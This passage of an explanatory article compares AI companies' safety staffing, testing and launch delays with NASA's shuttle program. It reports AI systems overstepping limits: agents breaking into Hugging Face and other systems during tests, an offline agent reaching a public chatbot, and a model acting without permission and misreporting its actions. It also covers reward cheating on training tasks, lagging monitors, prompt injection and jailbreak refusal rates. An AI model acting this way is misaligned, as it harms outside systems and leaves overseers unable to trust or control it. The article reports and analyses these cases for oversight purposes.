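| OpenAI | C | A Safety Systems group and an Alignment group, with at least eight subteams and projects | Included in Glass.ai's total |
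| Google DeepMind | C | An "extensive team" across the company | Included in Glass.ai's total |
| Meta | D+ | One team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security | Not in Glass.ai's count |
| xAI | F | No reply to the columnist | The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" |

OpenAI's answers show that it still does much of the kind of work its Superalignment team did. Its projects include automating alignment research, overseeing and controlling models, and testing whether models scheme against their users. But it has continued to form and disband teams. It disbanded another group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, according to the newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*.

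OpenAI also told the institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience". OpenAI didn't say how the money would be split between the two. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year, with resilience as one core area. It plans to support independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

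The foundation's commitment could matter a great deal because it might pay for checks that don't depend on a product team's budget. NASA created something similar after Columbia, an engineering center with its own funding. However, the commitment doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on its own safety teams. It is also about as hard to check as the compute pledge, because outsiders can't tell how much of the $25 billion will go to AI safety.

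Elon Musk's company, xAI, looks worse, but the evidence is thin. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* repeated claims that two recently departed employees had made to The Verge. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. Musk, however, said some of the recent departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

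The two anonymous former employees could be exaggerating, but the index's reviewers reached a similar view from public documents. If they are right, xAI has almost no safety staff, whereas NASA had one that was passive.

People have also left safety jobs at companies with larger teams. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mint. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plans for ads in ChatGPT. Neither is quoted complaining about staff or compute, so their resignations are better evidence of distrust in the companies' priorities than of underfunding.

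### Why the counts disagree

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly says that many of the company's safety goals need people from different departments to work together.

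Glass.ai's estimate could be too low or too high. Its method probably missed people with little or no public profile, but it also counted people with generic job titles, temporary research fellows and people who report bugs for rewards. The true number would have to be about three times the estimate for safety staff to make up a tenth of the four companies' workforce.

NASA's numbers were ambiguous in the same way, because its safety offices spent only a fraction of what the agency counted as safety and quality work. Anthropic's reply also resembles NASA's old argument against funding those offices centrally, which was that safety should be everyone's job. No AI company publishes what would be the most useful figure, the number of people who check models but aren't responsible for getting them released.

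Some safety work also improves the product, which makes it even harder to count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score well. This makes a chatbot less likely to help with something dangerous, but also more polite and useful. The Future of Life Institute's survey therefore asked companies to separate immediate product safety, including this technique, from longer-term research. A company's apparent safety spending could vary greatly depending on how much of its feedback training it counts.

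Job advertisements are another imperfect measure of safety staffing. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles* compared them and found the most safety openings at Anthropic, while OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring. At both companies, about 40 percent of openings were in sales and related work. But as Epoch AI, a research group, pointed out in its own study of job postings, advertisements show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with no openings might be neglected, or it might already be fully staffed.

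*How much of AI labs' research is safety* used publications instead: 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model rated how likely each work was to be about safety based on its title, and a statistical model then estimated how the share changed over time. This method is easy to repeat, but it is hard to tell from a title how many people or chips the work needed. Companies also choose what to publish, so one that kept its product research secret would appear to be doing mostly safety research.

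Headcount doesn't measure results either. The Mint column noted that a core team of roughly a dozen people did much of the prize-winning work on protein folding at Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000. A small safety team with good researchers and plenty of compute might achieve more than a large one without compute.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

In April 2026, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By then, Anthropic's models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its monitoring had not kept up with its own use of autonomous AI agents.

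The 150 engineers outnumbered the 119 people whom Glass.ai had counted as Anthropic's entire safety staff. But adding the two numbers would be wrong, because reliability work is partly about keeping a service running for paying customers, and security work also protects the company's trade secrets. The move was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

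The security team directed this effort, and the work took priority over other projects where necessary. NASA's safety offices had no such power over the shuttle program and had to ask it for money. A rich company can also lend 150 engineers for a few months, whereas NASA in the late 1990s had no specialists to spare.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company didn't say how many researchers moved, what share of its staff the 150 represented or how many stayed in their new roles. It admitted that the effort had missed one area, the testing of its models, particularly by outside organizations. In July it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during such tests.

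The same post contains the best evidence that checking can fall behind at a growing company. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, some of which have flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors reviewed the tasks, but a person had to rule on each one they flagged, and problems were appearing faster than the company could fix them. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms.

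Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month to rebuild the system, and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems. It had been investing in this monitoring for over a year, but the amount to check had grown faster. NASA developed a similar shortage by cutting staff, and could foresee it from its own workforce plans. At an AI company, total safety spending can rise while such a shortage develops, so spending figures may not reveal it.

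### Who has compared AI companies with the shuttle program?

Published comparisons of AI companies with NASA have mostly used the Challenger disaster rather than Columbia, and have focused more on culture and standards than on budgets.

In the essay *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025), Lee Pike writes that NASA had ignored engineers' warnings and pressed ahead despite known risks. Pike argues that it took a disaster to make NASA change its approach, and asks what event might do the same for AI. Pike is right about the months after Challenger, but NASA changed only partly, and it began cutting the shuttle budget about five years later.

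After the 1967 fire, NASA halted Apollo for 20 months, redesigned the command module and changed how it handled safety concerns, even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon. A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, argues that the landings would not have succeeded without the pause, and contrasts it with Challenger. The pause shows that an organization can stop work even when it has a competitor. But the reforms after the fire were weaker than the post suggests, because the new safety offices still depended for money on the programs they oversaw.

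*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses NASA as a good example. It says that NASA limits the chance of killing the crew on a crewed launch to 1 in 270, and that AI companies aim for nothing nearly as strict while endangering far more people. The contrast in ambition is fair, but setting a limit is easier than meeting it. By 2003, the shuttle had lost two crews in 113 flights, almost five times the rate that limit allows.

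The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes the comparison that best fits Columbia in an essay applying Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it obeys them. Companies release products with this known weakness and nothing terrible happens, so the weakness starts to seem acceptable. Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed the essay, had worried for some time that nobody would care until an attack did serious economic damage.

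Shuttle managers came to accept foam loss as orbiters kept landing safely despite it. That habit began in the 1980s, well before the budget cuts, so a well-funded AI company could develop it too.

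## What has happened at AI companies when safety work and a launch date conflicted?

In 2024 and 2025, people inside OpenAI told newspapers that the company was rushing its safety tests to meet launch dates. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back over safety, though this put them at some disadvantage. But in all these cases, the company that stood to profit from the model also decided when it was safe enough.

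### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

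The Post's three sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests were done in a week but said that was enough time to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". He added that the team was rethinking how it worked. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

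The representative also said that in April he had warned OpenAI's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that time would be tight, and they had agreed on a fallback. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When NASA ran short of time to test Node 2, its managers cut the tests and kept the date. OpenAI's plan would have let it keep the date without launching a model that had failed, provided that a week of testing was long enough to reveal the failure.

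The people who checked GPT-4o could not stop the launch themselves. A Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the risks and advised OpenAI's leaders. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time to study the results. The leaders, who had chosen the launch date, also decided whether to go ahead. The shuttle's program manager similarly had to balance schedule against safety.

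Formally, OpenAI had to show that GPT‑4o was safe. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, about three months after it launched the model to the public.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the Post's account suggests it should have failed. The complaint was that the company treated the tests as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

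### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its testers days to evaluate a new model, where it had once allowed months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Some now got less than a week, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

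OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, because a test that a computer runs overnight doesn't need a month of a tester's time. GPT-4 is also only one point of comparison, from a period when OpenAI released far fewer models. NASA could make a similar argument for many of the inspections it dropped.

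Some safety tests are harder to do quickly. Testers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on specialized material, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, o3-mini, gave a result of this kind only for the older GPT-4o. Nobody outside the company could tell whether o3-mini would have proved more dangerous.

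The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that it was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. That may well be true, but somebody should verify it. Shuttle managers heard a similar but incorrect assurance about the foam ramp's design.

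### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Google's incident happened in May, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google disclosed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked.

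Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of delays:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, with a large run on hold until 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until 3 September |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was "confident" of additional safeguards |
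| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research in which its leading models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In August, when much of the work on Astra was still paused, OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment workloads, whereas two years earlier its Superalignment team had struggled to get compute.

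This put the burden of proof where the Board had wanted NASA to put it. A training run stayed off until the researcher who wanted to restart it showed that it met the new security standard, even if nobody had shown that the run was dangerous.

But OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to resume. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also set the new security standard and judged when it had met it.

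### How OpenAI cleared Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities restricted to a smaller group of users.

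OpenAI's 2024 rule barred it from deploying a model rated above "medium", but those ratings took safeguards into account. Astra's rating described what the model could do, and its safeguards were judged separately. A model like Astra might therefore have passed under the 2024 rule if OpenAI had thought its safeguards were good enough. In both years, the result depended on how the company judged its own protections.

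OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was safer than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test set decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

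On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that the absence of observed failures in such tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning would have been more useful before the release. Shuttle managers had needed the same warning about foam.

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute published findings that fitted poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". In simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so both results may be right, but the institute found a weakness that OpenAI's best-known figures did not show.

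### The release OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of safety concerns overriding a launch date. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. In tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI announced the delay on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, where it could have promoted the model.

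Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the GPT-6.1 Astra model "didn't quite meet the bar". She told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks. A model that keeps going is more useful, but it is also more likely to go past the limits it was given.

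OpenAI's researchers got the outcome they wanted, unlike the engineers who wanted NASA to classify the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly. A colleague with a similar worry about the next model would have some reason to think that raising it was worthwhile.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its customers already had a very strong model and waiting was relatively easy, as it was for NASA with Starliner. Second, a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold a model that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people.

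Jain explained the decision publicly, but her statements don't show whether she made it or could have imposed it on Sam Altman, the chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI did give its board's Safety and Security Committee formal authority to stop model releases, and Altman left the committee, according to the Verge article *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The committee's members also sit on OpenAI's main board, so they don't answer to the executives who set launch dates but do share responsibility for the company's success.

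OpenAI had also stopped a training run the week before. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reported that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That response was slow for a computer system, but somebody clearly had the authority to stop the run.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

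Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted when OpenAI delayed Astra.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

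This argument has some merit, since a pause at one company does not stop its rivals from building their models. But it applies whenever a rival is close behind, which is nearly always the case among the leading American companies, so a company could use it to justify releasing almost anything.

A written promise also gives a company's employees a rule to cite. Columbia's engineers had none when they wanted pictures of the wing. Before February, an Anthropic researcher who thought a model was becoming dangerous could point to the policy, but afterwards the researcher would have had to persuade managers that stopping was worth the commercial cost.

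Anthropic went on to delay models anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he called for laws to slow AI development and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He still thought stopping or pausing AI altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

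Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January.

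Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that it postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

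NASA grounded its shuttles in 1999 after a launch with two close calls. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic slowed down before anything had gone wrong with the model in question. That is considerably harder to do, although Anthropic had had other incidents that year.

### How much did the delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly supports him. At Anthropic's invitation, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

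But Anthropic's six-week delay affected only one stage of one model, and the company could keep improving and selling the models it had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released new versions of its two top models on 9 November. Ten days later, the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion.

The post's main objection is that outsiders can't verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. NASA's Node 2 deadline was at least public, and investigators could later read the managers' own charts to see what had happened to it.

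Anthropic had, however, already mentioned the delay on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling its shares. In it, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Securities law was a better check on this safety claim than anything written about AI, because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties. The blogger believed the delay was real for that reason, but also took the earlier disclosure as a sign that the company was repackaging old news.

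Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but the critic noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back launches had led to "costly delays". The company now has to explain such costs to shareholders, who have no particular duty to put safety first.

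Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so the promise's effect will depend largely on how the company classifies each project.

### Rivals, and staff who can leave

NASA answered to one government and had no rival carrier, so no competitor would have launched a module first if the agency had delayed Node 2 by two months. An AI company that waits two months may lose customers, and it can sincerely doubt that waiting made anyone safer. This pressure is harder to relieve than NASA's was, because no single manager or government can move the date.

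Competition can also help the people who check the models. An AI safety researcher who objects to how a company operates can often move to a rival, and companies compete hard for such people, whereas a shuttle engineer who objected to how NASA ran the program had no other shuttle operator to join. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

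The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less convinced. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suggests that candidates may praise a company's safety practices to fit in, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. He also thinks the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, so copying them would not be enough.

Staff have also become more willing to speak in public. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about dangers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) used the same phrase for his own plan to slow development.

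The letter may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave were the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. It is also easier to sign a letter about a whole industry, alongside a thousand colleagues, than to tell your own manager that next month's launch has to wait. Nobody at NASA wanted to say that the Node 2 launch had to wait.

### Who pays the outside checkers?

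In 2024 Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies were following their own safety policies. Dario Amodei conceded a similar point in September 2026. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

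His remedy is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes evaluators who could enter the company's offices, read its internal risk assessments and publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators by the end of November. In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages similar steps.

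Evaluators like these could have told the public whether Anthropic really moved its training date, but they could not have moved it themselves. Their access also depends on the company's consent, so they might be reluctant to publish something that could lead the company to withdraw it.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. American bank examiners work for the government, and banks help fund the system through compulsory fees. A bank can't ask an examiner to leave, or cut its fees because it dislikes the findings. But Amodei's description of the evaluators' role doesn't settle who should pay them. METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Declining payment avoids the problem NASA's safety offices had, but it leaves the work dependent on donors.

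Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so its budget doesn't depend on the companies it tests. But it has no general power to block a release.

Amodei wants legislation to go further. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models before release and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. He has also proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. These are still only proposals, but they would give someone outside the company a veto and put the burden of proof on the developer.

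An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. An audit may come too late to affect a particular launch, since a company can release several models between audits. It could still reveal that tests were being skipped, much as NASA's auditors could spot a pattern in a contractor's paperwork.

Companies normally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. If AI audits work the same way, the auditor will be independent of any one product team but will still want the company's business the next year. The safety director at NASA's Johnson Space Center complained of much the same danger in 1989.
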